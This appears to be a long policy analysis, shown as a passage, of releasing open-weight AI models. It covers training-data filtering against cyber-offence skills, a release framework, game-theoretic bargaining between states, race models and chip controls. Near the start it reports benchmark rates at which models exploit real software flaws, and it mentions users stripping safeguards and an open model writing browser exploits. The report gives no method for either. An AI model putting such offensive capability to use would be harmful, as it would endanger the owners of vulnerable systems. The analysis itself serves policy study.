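Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. If the model never learned an ability, users can't unlock it simply by removing refusals. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data worked ten times better against hostile fine-tuning than defences added after training. By contrast, researchers have repeatedly reversed the effects of methods meant to remove knowledge from a trained model. Filtering can't stop someone from giving the model the missing information later, for example by letting it search a collection of documents.

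Moonshot tried filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro. During development, the company noticed that the model was steadily getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. It traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its results. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

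The company then compared the filtered model with an otherwise similar version trained without the filtering. Each task used a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without filtering | 90.5% |
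| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

Filtering roughly doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But it removed less than 10 percentage points of the unfiltered model's 57-point improvement over K3, so attackers who switch from K3 to its filtered successor still get a far better tool.

Filtering may have achieved so little because finding flaws takes much the same skills as ordinary programming, and Moonshot wanted to keep those skills. K3.1 Pro also starts from the same base as K3, so filtering probably didn't affect what K3 had already learned. Filtering might work better for biology, where a developer can leave out specialised facts about pathogens without making the model worse at writing software. Someone with the weights could also push the figure above 81% by training the model on security material again.

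Maier calls the comparison rare and useful, and suggests that other developers, both open and closed, could be asked for the same figures. Outsiders could then judge how much a precaution achieved, rather than knowing only that the developer took it.

### What the framework for open-weight models asks

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 covers the whole process from planning a model to monitoring it after release. It asks developers to take these steps, among others:

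- Before training, estimate how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards, and choose its size and data accordingly.
- Before release, try to remove the safeguards and draw out the model's most dangerous abilities, and give auditors full access to the weights.
- Compare the model with existing open and closed ones, and test again after any major change.
- Publish documentation that lets outsiders check the model.
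- After release, watch public copies and reports of misuse for signs of trouble.

The developer then places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone modifies the model, and the developer may publish the weights. In the yellow zone, it should release the model in a more limited or gradual way. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the only measures left in the framework are those taken by the rest of society, such as better cyber defences.

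The framework gives weight to worst-case misuse, and it comes partly from a developer, Z.AI. But it is voluntary, and it relies on developers' overall judgment of the risk rather than a numerical limit that might bind them, so two careful companies could put the same model in different zones.

Citing the risk of misuse, Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Epoch AI then used the model to write the Firefox exploits. Z.AI may have judged that the benefits outweighed such risks, or its tests may have missed them.

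### Countries that had no say

Tse and colleagues make the acceptable level of risk depend partly on the resilience of the "receiving society", meaning how well it can withstand and recover from harm. But a public release sends the same weights to many societies, including countries with strong cyber defences and countries where hospitals run software that nobody has updated for years. The developer makes one decision for all these countries, even though a release that adds little risk in Britain may add much more elsewhere.

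The benefits and harms may also fall on different countries. A country needs chips, electricity and engineers to gain much from a frontier model, but even if it lacks them, someone abroad can run the model on rented machines to attack its banks. The poorest countries could benefit least from a release and be least able to defend themselves against it. Hosted models can cause harm across borders too, but a foreign government can at least ask the provider to close an attacker's account.

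Victims may be unable to hold anyone responsible. If criminals attack a Kenyan hospital with a Chinese model whose safeguards were removed by a stranger in a third country, the hospital may never learn which model they used. Bengio and colleagues also note that it is unclear who should be held responsible for a modified model.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that all states, including rivals, have an interest in keeping powerful AI from terrorists, and that openly available weights make it more likely that terrorists will get it. Even a government that welcomes free models might therefore want a say in which ones developers publish.

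Few governments have a say in whether a model's weights are released. MacCarthy reports that the US government's voluntary safety reviews apparently leave out open-weight models, and he argues that they should cover them. He accepts that American law can't easily reach companies and computers abroad, so he recommends that the United States and China cooperate on dangerous models. Such an agreement would still exclude most countries from the decision. China's October draft would give Beijing notice before a Chinese company publishes a model on its restricted list, but Kenya would get no advance notice.

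## What an unconditional gift can and cannot buy in a negotiation

A government that fears another country's AI programme may want that country to train smaller models, admit inspectors or stop some kinds of research. In return, it could offer access to its own models. Such a trade works only if each side expects the other to keep its word, and publishing those models' weights changes what each side must trust the other to do.

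### The commitment problem

Suppose the United States promised to share its future models with China if Chinese labs stopped training frontier models. The Chinese labs would have to stop straight away, while the United States would have to keep its promise for years. Once the labs had fallen far behind, the United States would have little to fear from breaking that promise. Chinese officials can foresee this, so they might turn down a deal that would leave both countries better off.

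Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The standard account is *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), which explains why states fight when some peaceful settlement would leave both better off. One reason, Fearon argues, is that no authority can make states keep their agreements, so a state cannot bind itself to give up an advantage it will have later. This can lead to war even if both states know each other's aims perfectly.

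In Fearon's game, two states divide something worth 1 in every period. State A demands a share, and state B either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps everything from then on. A's chance of winning is p₁ in the first period and p₂, which is higher, in all later ones. War costs B an amount c, and a payoff that comes one period later is worth only δ times as much to either state. Once A is stronger, it will demand the largest share that B would accept rather than fight. B therefore attacks in the first period if:

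δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

As a made-up example, let A's chance of winning rise from 50% to 70%, with δ at 0.9 and c at 1. From the second period on, A will take 80% and leave B 20%. Even if A gives B everything in the first period, peace is worth only 2.8 to B in total. If B attacks at once, it has a 50% chance of a prize worth 10 and loses 1 by fighting, for an expected value of 4. Both states would prefer an equal split forever, worth 5 to each, but B attacks because it can't trust A to keep to that split once A is stronger.

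B can reason this way without expecting an invasion, because it wants to avoid the terms a stronger A would impose in peacetime. B would not attack over a small shift in power. If A's chance of winning rose only to 55%, for example, B could get up to 4.15 from peace. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) traces several apparently different causes of war to large, rapid shifts in power. A promise to share AI should likewise be hardest to believe when the leader expects its lead to grow suddenly.

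*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests several ways to make such promises more credible. A government can build a record of kept promises, sign treaties, admit outside inspectors or agree on penalties in advance. Both sides can also start with small, reversible steps. For example, China might halt its programme without dismantling it, so it could restart if the United States broke the deal.

Justen warns that none of this may work late in AI development. A leader with new weapons and enormous wealth might be able to break almost any promise with few consequences. If other governments believe this could happen, rightly or wrongly, that is enough for them to refuse a deal.

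### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a rival would lose 4 units of value by exercising restraint and gain 6 from access to the leader's models. If both sides were certain to keep their promises, the deal would leave the rival better off by 2.

If the leader can withdraw access, the rival gives up 4 for a chance of getting 6. It should accept only if it thinks the chance that the leader will keep its promise is above two thirds, because 6 × ⅔ = 4. At even odds, it would expect to lose 1. The order that cut off Fable 5 in June 2026 probably lowered many governments' estimates of this chance.

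If the leader hands over the weights first, the rival no longer has to worry about losing access, but the leader now has to trust the rival to keep its side of the deal. The rival has no reason to do so, because restraint would still lower its payoff by 4 and bring it nothing more.

The rival would have a reason to comply if it expected further releases worth more than 4 in return. But those releases are only promises, so the rival again has to judge whether the leader will keep them. Only future releases can influence the rival's behaviour, because the leader can't take back the weights it has already released.

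| What the leader offers | Rival's expected gain if it holds back | Rival's expected gain if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access, with a promise certain to hold | 6 − 4 = 2 | 0 |
| Hosted access, with a promise 50% likely to hold | 3 − 4 = −1 | 0 |
| Weights first and nothing later | 6 − 4 = 2 | 6 |
| Weights first, then releases worth 5 if the rival holds back | 6 + 5 − 4 = 7 | 6 |
| Weights published for everyone | 6 − 4 = 2 | 6 |

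If the leader publishes the weights, the rival gets them even if it doesn't comply or negotiate. The leader could threaten to stop publishing if the rival misbehaves, but stopping would also punish Kenya, Brazil and the leader's own software companies. The rival might therefore reasonably doubt that the leader would carry out the threat.

Private deliveries in small steps work better. Suppose the deal has four rounds, and in each one the rival first gives up 1 by holding back and then receives a model worth 1.5. To hold back, the rival must still believe the chance of delivery is above two thirds, but it risks only 1 at a time, and each delivery gives it some evidence about the next. But if both sides know which round is the last, the leader has no reason to deliver in it, so the rival has no reason to hold back. The same reasoning can then apply to each earlier round, so an open-ended arrangement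 is safer than a fixed schedule.

Releases by other developers affect the bargain too. If the rival can already download a model nearly as good as the leader's, access might be worth 2 to it instead of 6. Even a promise of access that was certain to be kept would then not make up for a loss of 4. A developer outside the negotiation can therefore weaken another country's conditional offer by publishing its own weights.

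### Stafford and Trager's game

In the example, access has a fixed value. In a real race, what a state receives also affects how well it could compete if the deal collapsed. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models this effect as a game. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons.

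Two states are developing AI, and the leader starts at least one discovery ahead. Both know how large the gap is. In each period, the game runs as follows:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A state that does research has a probability ν of making a discovery. It also has a probability φ of causing an accident, which costs both states λ.
3. Any discovery that advances the frontier has a probability θ of being "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then gains τ in every later period, and the loser pays κ.
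4. If the race continues, the state that is ahead decides how many of its discoveries to share.

Every discovery is worth α per period. If only one state has it, that state gets the full amount, and if both have it, they get half each. Sharing a discovery therefore transfers α/2 per period from the leader to the other state, the laggard.

Stafford and Trager look for conditions under which the two states would keep to a bargain in which the laggard stops its research and the leader shares one older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, they go back to competing for good.

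The leader gains because it is certain to reach transformative AI first and avoids the accidents that the laggard's research would cause. The laggard gives up its chance of winning but receives a growing stock of technology without paying for research.

#### Why the gap matters

A large lead prevents a race in the game if each ordinary discovery is worth little, because a state with no hope of winning gives up. If discoveries are worth more, even a state with almost no chance of winning keeps researching to get their benefits.

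Stafford and Trager illustrate this with a case in which α is 0.9, τ is 1 and κ is 4. A state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and each frontier discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative AI.

| Gap in discoveries | Would the leader keep the deal? | Would the laggard keep it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Race |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Deal |
| 3 or more | No | Yes | Race |

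Both sides prefer the deal only at a gap of two. At a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up. At three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. With other numbers, both sides can prefer the deal at more than one gap size.

The effect requires discoveries to come quickly, with each unlikely to end the race. Their ordinary benefits must be moderate, because no gap allows a deal if they are too valuable. The stakes of the race must also be high. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the laggard would accept a deal at any gap, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to share anything.

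If accidents are very harmful, a large gap no longer prevents a deal, because the leader may share even with a state that is far behind, just to stop that state's research.

#### Why sharing technology can work where payments fail

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out of the race. The leader would go on making discoveries while the laggard made none, so the gap would grow until the laggard was too far behind to compete and the leader could stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would rejoin the race shortly before that point. The leader, expecting this, would stop paying even earlier. Each side would keep planning to quit earlier than the other, until neither wanted to make the deal at all.

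Shared technology avoids this because it keeps the gap between the leader and the laggard constant. If the leader stops sharing, the laggard can still resume the race from the same distance behind, so the leader always has a reason to keep sharing.

Stafford and Trager mention API access as another way to compensate the laggard, since it lets a state use technology without learning how it works. A state that relied on API access would fall further behind in its own knowledge, as it would if it took payments. This is a reason to give a rival something it can keep and build on.

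Payments can work when discoveries come slowly, though, because a laggard may expect enough years of payments to accept. In some versions of the game, only payments work. Not everything a recipient can keep has the advantage of shared technology, either. Stafford and Trager point out that a state that has received a single lump sum can go on racing. A single release of weights has the same weakness, because the leader has nothing left to withhold.

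#### What happens when states can cheat in secret

Real governments can't see everything a rival's labs are doing. In one extension of the game, the laggard can do research in secret, and only an accident would reveal it. Some deals then collapse because the laggard would gain by cheating, but others survive, especially if transformative AI is far off or accidents are likely and damaging.

In another extension, the laggard can't see whether the leader has made a discovery. The leader therefore shares one discovery on a fixed schedule. If bad luck leaves the leader with nothing to share, the laggard can't distinguish this from cheating, and the deal ends. Such an agreement always has some chance of collapsing, but both states can still find it worth making.

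*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) similarly finds that the threat of renewed racing can keep two AI companies from going too fast, but that hidden capabilities make this harder.

#### The nuclear precedent

Stafford and Trager's real-world case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that did not have it. Many of those states objected to a system that let five countries keep their weapons and gave the others nothing. American intelligence had judged some of the objectors capable of building a bomb within a decade. The superpowers then added guarantees of help with civilian nuclear technology, and the United Nations General Assembly approved the treaty.

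About 40 countries are able to develop nuclear weapons, and nine have done so. How much of this restraint is due to the civilian nuclear help promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty is hard to know, since many countries also relied on an ally's nuclear protection. Some historians doubt that the treaty was a trade of help for restraint. Other studies find that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes a country less likely to start a weapons programme.

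The treaty is also a precedent for conditional help. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most major suppliers began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements. They could set this condition because a reactor goes to one named customer, who needs the supplier's help for years afterwards, whereas someone who has downloaded a model's weights does not need the developer's.

### How far the game fits published weights

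In some respects, publishing weights resembles the sharing in Stafford and Trager's game. The recipient can keep what it gets, and a leader that publishes last year's model whenever it finishes a new one would keep a roughly constant lead.

But the bargain depends on the leader being able to stop sharing with a state that cheats. A public release removes that option unless the leader stops publishing for everyone. Stafford and Trager suggest that limiting a technology's spread is useful partly because it preserves the technology's value as something to trade.

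Weights also contain less than the knowledge the states share in the game, where the laggard can build on a shared discovery as if it had made it itself. But a state that closed its labs for five years and relied on downloaded weights would have good models and might still struggle to train the next one. Its threat to rejoin the race would become less believable, as it would under a deal based on payments. The models could partly make up for this by helping engineers write code and run experiments.

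The game also assumes that shared technology causes no new accidents, because the leader has already tested it. This is a poor assumption for model weights, since users can remove a model's safeguards and use it for new purposes.

The game differs most from current open-weight releases in who does the sharing. In the game, only the leader has anything to share. Today's best open weights come from Chinese labs that trail the American leaders and don't ask the United States to hold back in return, so their releases are weak evidence of whether a leader could trade technology for restraint. The game is a much stronger argument for sharing knowledge with a particular rival under an agreement than for publishing weights.

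### Giving without asking for anything

A defender of unconditional release could accept all of this and reply that the leader may only want to make other countries less afraid of its lead, not win concessions from them.

Fearon gives this idea some support. A rising state may do well to give away some of the sources of its new strength, because this can remove a rival's reason to attack. European powers once followed a similar custom, expecting a state that gained territory to let the others make compensating gains. In the example of the two states, B would stay at peace if A shared enough strength to keep A's chance of winning at 55% instead of 70%. A would not have to promise anything about its later behaviour.

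An unconditional gift works by changing what the recipient can do, and is much weaker evidence of what the giver intends. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It finds that making a large sacrifice up front is a weak signal. An aggressive state would make the same sacrifice, because it has even more to gain than a peaceful one from keeping its rivals calm until it is too strong to stop.

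By this reasoning, China should not infer much about American intentions from the revenue a US company gives up when it publishes a model. Even if it did, a later administration might have different aims. But China would still have its copies of the weights, and they would be just as useful if that administration were hostile.

How much a release reassures other governments depends on what the leader withholds. A government that has the leader's last model may still fear the next one. It may also fear that the leader is using a stronger model internally, since publishing a model does not show that no better one exists.

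The leader has its own reason to hesitate, because a gift that strengthens a rival can put the rival in a better position to demand more. Fearon's example is Finland, which in 1939 refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use the islands to press for more, and their refusal contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

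Fearon adds that this problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible concession would shift power abruptly. A leader can release weights in fairly small steps. A release that gives a rival three months of progress is unlikely to change the balance of power much, but releasing the leader's best model after a sudden breakthrough might.

Even partial reassurance can be useful. Patell and Guest point out that adversaries are probably unsure whether AI can give any state a decisive advantage, whether the United States would get that advantage, and whether it would use it against them. If a rival already doubts all three, a modest gift might be enough to keep it from doing something drastic.

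It is less certain that the gift earns goodwill. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) suggests that sharing AI benefits may be another form of soft-power rivalry between the United States and China, much like foreign aid. It warns that what a leading country calls sharing may look like dependency to the recipient. Releasing weights permanently addresses part of this concern, but recipients may still suspect the giver's motives. They can also accept the gift without taking sides, as do the Southeast Asian developers who combine American and Chinese models.

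A gift is also weaker evidence of reliability than a kept promise. A company that publishes a model when it suits its business shows that it is sometimes generous. Other countries would have more reason to trust it if it promised a release in advance and then went ahead even though keeping the model private had become more profitable.

### When a condition becomes coercion

If a leader wants something in return, it has to attach conditions. Dennis and colleagues think conditions could help get countries to follow common safety standards. All countries may be safer if everyone follows them, but each can gain by ignoring them while the others comply. Making access to AI depend on compliance could make ignoring the standards less attractive.

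The same power to withhold access can serve other purposes. Dennis and colleagues describe several ways in which a conditional offer could turn into coercion:

- A leading state could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to lift the restriction in return for concessions.
- It could offer access on good terms, wait until another country depended on it, and then threaten to cut it off.
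- It could forbid recipients to develop competing models, or require them to use its own companies' cloud services.

Extending the worked example shows how dependence changes a bargain. Suppose a country gains 6 from hosted access and has moved its tax office and hospitals onto the service. If it would also have to spend 3 on replacing those systems, it would lose 9 if the provider cut it off. The provider could then demand concessions worth almost 9, although the country would never have agreed to give up more than 6 at the start.

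If the country had the weights, the provider could withhold only the next model. If that model's improvement over the released one were worth 1 to the country, the country would refuse any demand that would leave it worse off by more than 1.

Many non-nuclear states accepted the limits in the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they wanted a safer world, but Dennis and colleagues note that the lasting inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states has become increasingly contentious. Monitoring raises a similar difficulty for AI. A provider may need to see how a country uses shared computers to make sure it isn't building something dangerous, but this supervision takes away some of the independence that sharing was meant to give the country.

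A treaty could allow a provider to cut a country off only for certain reasons, such as a proven breach of a safety rule. This would help only if the provider kept to the treaty, so the country would again be relying on a stronger state's promise. A provider that can punish a country for breaking a safety agreement can use the same power to punish it for its votes at the United Nations.

### Which countries have restraint to sell

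The case for conditions is strongest when the other country could do something that the leader badly wants to prevent, such as training its own frontier model. Very few countries could do that. Kenya, for example, has no frontier programme to give up, so conditions on its access would do little to restrain the race and would mostly give the leader influence over Kenya's other policies. Weights that nobody can take back protect such countries from threats to cut off access and support their independence, and the leader gives up little leverage that matters for safety.

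If the leader wants a close rival to stop a dangerous training run or accept inspectors, it needs to offer something valuable that it can still withhold. Once the leader has published the weights, it can no longer withhold them.

Saving the best offers for close rivals can encourage countries to race. Justen warns that they may speed up their AI programmes to have more to bargain with. In Stafford and Trager's game, a state that falls too far behind may get no offer at all, so a government that hopes for a deal has a reason to stay in the race until it gets one.

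A leader might therefore want to give weights freely to countries that pose no threat and bargain with the few that do. It can't do this by publishing them, because if Kenya can download the weights, so can China.

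## Whether open release slows or speeds a race between states

If a leading American lab published the weights of its best model, the Chinese government could feel less pressure to hurry, or Chinese labs could use the model to move faster. Either effect would matter because developers in a close race may cut safety work to stay ahead.

### How a release could calm a race

A government that expects others to shut it out of AI's benefits has a strong reason to build its own models quickly. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argues that developers who expect to share fully in the benefits even if someone else wins the race have less reason to put speed before safety and should find it easier to cooperate.

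Release also shrinks the reward for being first. A company that publishes each model as soon as it is ready can't charge monopoly prices for it, and a state whose rivals have the same model can't use it to dominate them. Smaller rewards might slow research, because companies invest partly in the expectation of profiting from exclusive ideas. Bostrom thinks a general rule requiring openness could therefore reduce their spending, but he finds the overall effect unclear because openness also saves developers from repeating each other's work.

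States don't need to steal model weights they can download for free, and NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, a 2024 analysis from the US telecommunications agency, suggests that access to American open models could discourage foreign states from creating their own. But those states could spend the savings on training engineers or on other technologies, and their spies would still want the models and training methods that the leader kept secret.

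In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which unsafe development helped them catch up, and those who were behind were more likely to choose it. This is some evidence for helping countries that are behind, though the players were not governments. The finding also covers only the behaviour of those who are behind, while a release puts pressure on the leader too.

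### How much a rival gains

Engineers in a country that is behind in AI can use a downloaded model to help build their next one. They can study how it works, generate training data with it and use it to write code. NTIA noted in 2024 that leading labs had already matched Llama 2 by following its published design and training process.

How much an open release speeds up a rival state depends on how soon the rival would have had a similar model anyway. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that keeping a model private delays only those who can't get a substitute by stealing weights, distilling a hosted model or downloading a foreign one. If a rival finds substitutes at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt), and a release gives it something new only in that case.

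Suppose one rival would need three months on average to find a substitute, and another would need two years:

| Time since release | Chance the fast rival would still have no substitute | Chance the slow rival would still have none |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 37% | 88% |
| 1 year | 2% | 61% |

Releasing a model's weights gives a short boost to a rival state that could soon build a comparable model itself, and a large, lasting gain to one that would take much longer. China is probably closer to the first case for general-purpose models, since its labs already publish weights for models about three months behind the best closed ones. A lead of a few months can still matter if each model helps to build the next.

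### Why a short lead leaves less room to pause

Bostrom's main worry about openness is that it narrows the gaps between competitors. He uses "openness" to mean promptly publishing source code, algorithms and research ideas, which shares more than releasing weights alone does. If every lab knows the same methods, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them can build models near the frontier.

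A leader with close competitors can't easily slow down for safety. Bostrom imagines a safety mechanism that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the system is finished. A team that does this work may lose its lead to a less careful one. The same could happen if the safe version of its system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. With a long lead, the team could accept the slower version until it found something better. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

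With open-weight models only three months behind, a six-month pause by the closed labs might seem certain to cost them the lead. But a follower slows down as it approaches a leader that has stopped, because it has less left to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how many months the follower needs to catch up:

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

Here G is the gap in capability, a is the follower's monthly progress from its own research, and δ is the share of the gap it closes each month by picking up the leader's methods. In one example, a follower that is six months behind gets about 80% of its initial progress from the leader and needs 12 months to catch up, twice the original lead. With the same mix of copying and research, a three-month lead would allow a pause of about six months.

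Anything that helps the follower learn faster reduces this room. If δ doubled, the 12 months would fall to about eight. Weights reveal only some of the methods behind a model, so publishing them would probably raise δ less than publishing the training code would. Gan chose illustrative inputs rather than measuring them, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

Two countries with equally good models would also find it harder to keep an agreement to pause. In Gan's main example, with one country six months behind, the two can sustain a monitored pause for about 19 months. If they start equal, this falls to about 12 months when a 12-month lead would be decisive. When a six-month lead would be decisive, they can't sustain a pause at all, because the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating would outweigh the agreement's value to them.

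#### Bostrom's reasons for openness

Bostrom still sees large benefits in openness. In the near term, it spreads useful technology cheaply. In the long term, it makes competition closer, so one small group is less likely to control advanced AI and keep the benefits for itself. Openness also lets outside researchers examine the systems, and they may be less inclined than the developers to overestimate how safe the systems are.

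Some of these gains don't require a developer to give away its technology. Bostrom considers openness about safety methods almost always good, and he also supports openness about a project's goals and governance. He is much more doubtful about sharing code and scientific methods. He judges that closer competition, on balance, raises the risk of a permanent global catastrophe.

A developer could ease the conflict by publishing freely while AI is far from dangerous and stopping when the risks grow. By then, most of what it had published would have spread even without publication. But a developer that is free to stop hasn't committed itself to sharing the most advanced AI, and its rivals would need that commitment to feel reassured. Bostrom acknowledges this problem, which also applies to releasing weights.

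### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts the worry about close races into a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

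Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the teams' "enmity". At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then expect a payoff of about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is at least as large as e. The risk of disaster is:

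1 − Δ/e

| Lead, Δ | Risk if enmity is 1 | Risk if enmity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (small) | 90% | 80% |
| 0.4 (large) | 60% | 20% |

Releasing weights could change both the lead and the enmity in the formula. Suppose the leader starts with a lead of 0.4 and enmity is 0.5. If a release cuts the lead to 0.1 and changes nothing else, the risk rises from 20% to 80%. But Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technology among the ways to reduce enmity. If the release also cut enmity to 0.125, the risk would stay at 20%. A release therefore makes this race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

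Enmity depends on what teams expect to lose if a rival builds the decisive system, so releasing today's model may do little to reduce it.

#### More teams and more information

Release could also bring new teams into the race. Armstrong and colleagues calculate the average risk when chance determines each team's capability, somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that capability matters more for winning than cutting corners does. With μ at 1.5 and enmity at 1, their formulas give these risks:

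| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 25% | 70% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 75% |
| Every team's capability | 52% | 75% |

Adding teams increases the risk in this example, though it can reduce the risk in some races where each team knows only its own capability. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting the same resources among more companies shifts spending towards speed.

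The table also shows that teams with no information take fewer risks, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a clear reason to cut safety. This result is about information, which a lab can release separately from weights. It can publish test scores and keep the weights, or publish an old model's weights and hide how good its new one is. In the race model, information changes what teams know but not their capabilities. Publishing weights gives rivals some of the capability itself, so its main effect would be on the lead.

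Later research also finds more benefit in information about rivals' capabilities. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reports that making capabilities public reduces risk except in highly rivalrous races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Fudenberg and Koh find that companies gain more from breaking a mutual slowdown the longer they can hide their progress, because they can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. On the other hand, Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) shows how a lab's public warning about a dangerous ability can reveal that the lab is ahead and prompt a competitor to make its next investment sooner. Publishing an unexpectedly strong model could have the same effect.

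The precipice model leaves out much else that matters for open weights. It has one prize and one winner, with no useful products along the way and no opportunity to pause. Only the winner's system can cause a disaster, so the model excludes criminals who misuse published weights. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also assumes a disaster harms every team equally. A government that expected a rival's accident to do most of its damage abroad would have less reason to be careful.

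### Why laggards publish and leaders don't

Armstrong and colleagues don't let teams decide whether to share their technology. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, make this the only decision in the race. A developer that publishes its model moves forward, because outsiders improve the model and good engineers want to work there. Its rivals also move forward, because they can learn from the model. Each developer tries to get as far ahead of its best rival as possible, or as little behind as possible:

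payoff = own position − position of the best rival

A developer therefore publishes if its own gain is larger than the resulting improvement in the best rival's position. The best rival may be a different company after the release.

Suppose developers A, B and C start at positions 10, 8 and 5. A would gain 1 by publishing its model, and so would C. C's model would help A by 0.5 and B by 2, while A's model would help B by 2 and C by 3.

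| Developer | Nobody publishes | Only C publishes | Only A publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10.5 | 11 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 8 |

C publishes because doing so reduces its distance from the front from 5 to 4.5, while A keeps its model closed because publishing would cut its lead from 2 to 1. Mladenovic and colleagues similarly conclude that developers far behind have the most reason to publish, since the leaders learn little from their models.

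C's decision also reduces A's lead over B from 2 to 0.5, even though A has published nothing. A leading state that keeps its own weights secret can still lose much of its lead if a weaker competitor releases a model that helps the runner-up.

Mladenovic and colleagues also study whether such races settle into a stable outcome, in which no developer would gain by changing its decision alone. They prove that such an outcome always exists if developers can publish part of a model, such as the weights without the training code. If developers must publish everything or nothing, determining whether any stable outcome involves publication is computationally hard in general, though standard software can do it for a few developers.

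Chinese labs publish and the leading American ones mostly don't, as the model predicts. This is weak support for the theory, because a shortage of chips and foreign distrust of Chinese services also give Chinese labs reason to publish. The model also has no safety variable, and social benefit in it means total scientific progress. Progress is fastest when everybody publishes, as long as each release helps the developers involved. Someone who worries about a race could count that faster progress as a harm.

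### Open weights and chip controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips partly to slow rivals' development of military AI. NTIA warned in 2024 that open weights could undercut these controls, because a country with a downloaded model doesn't need the chips used to train it.

A country that uses released weights instead of training its own model can save a large amount of computing. A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs 70 million chip-hours, which would occupy 8,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips for about a year.

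NTIA listed possible military uses of open models, such as recognising targets, simulating combat and coordinating drone swarms. The developer would not see these uses, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft were able to disrupt hackers linked to foreign governments because the hackers were using OpenAI's hosted models. NTIA said it didn't know how much open models added to what foreign militaries could do without them.

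The analysis dates from a time when many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries. The best open weights are now Chinese, so American releases such as Amazon's Ergo probably save China little training. NTIA's warning would apply much more strongly if an American lab released the weights of one of the leading closed models.

Even then, chip controls would keep some of their effect, because China would still need chips to run the model for millions of users and to train a successor. If both countries had the same weights and methods, more of the remaining difference between them would come from computing power, as Bostrom's argument implies. A release can therefore weaken the controls' effect on a rival's current models while making the controls more important for the next generation.

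### The proposal to end nuclear secrecy

The US government considered giving up a technological monopoly in 1946. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and the plants that could make bomb material. The United States would hand over its facilities to this authority and share its nuclear knowledge with it.

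Part of the consultants' reasoning resembles the case for open weights. They expected other countries to catch up within 5 to 20 years whatever the United States did, and secret national programmes to be "a constant source of fear, incitement and friction" in the meantime. They argued that it was better to give up the monopoly deliberately and get some security in return.

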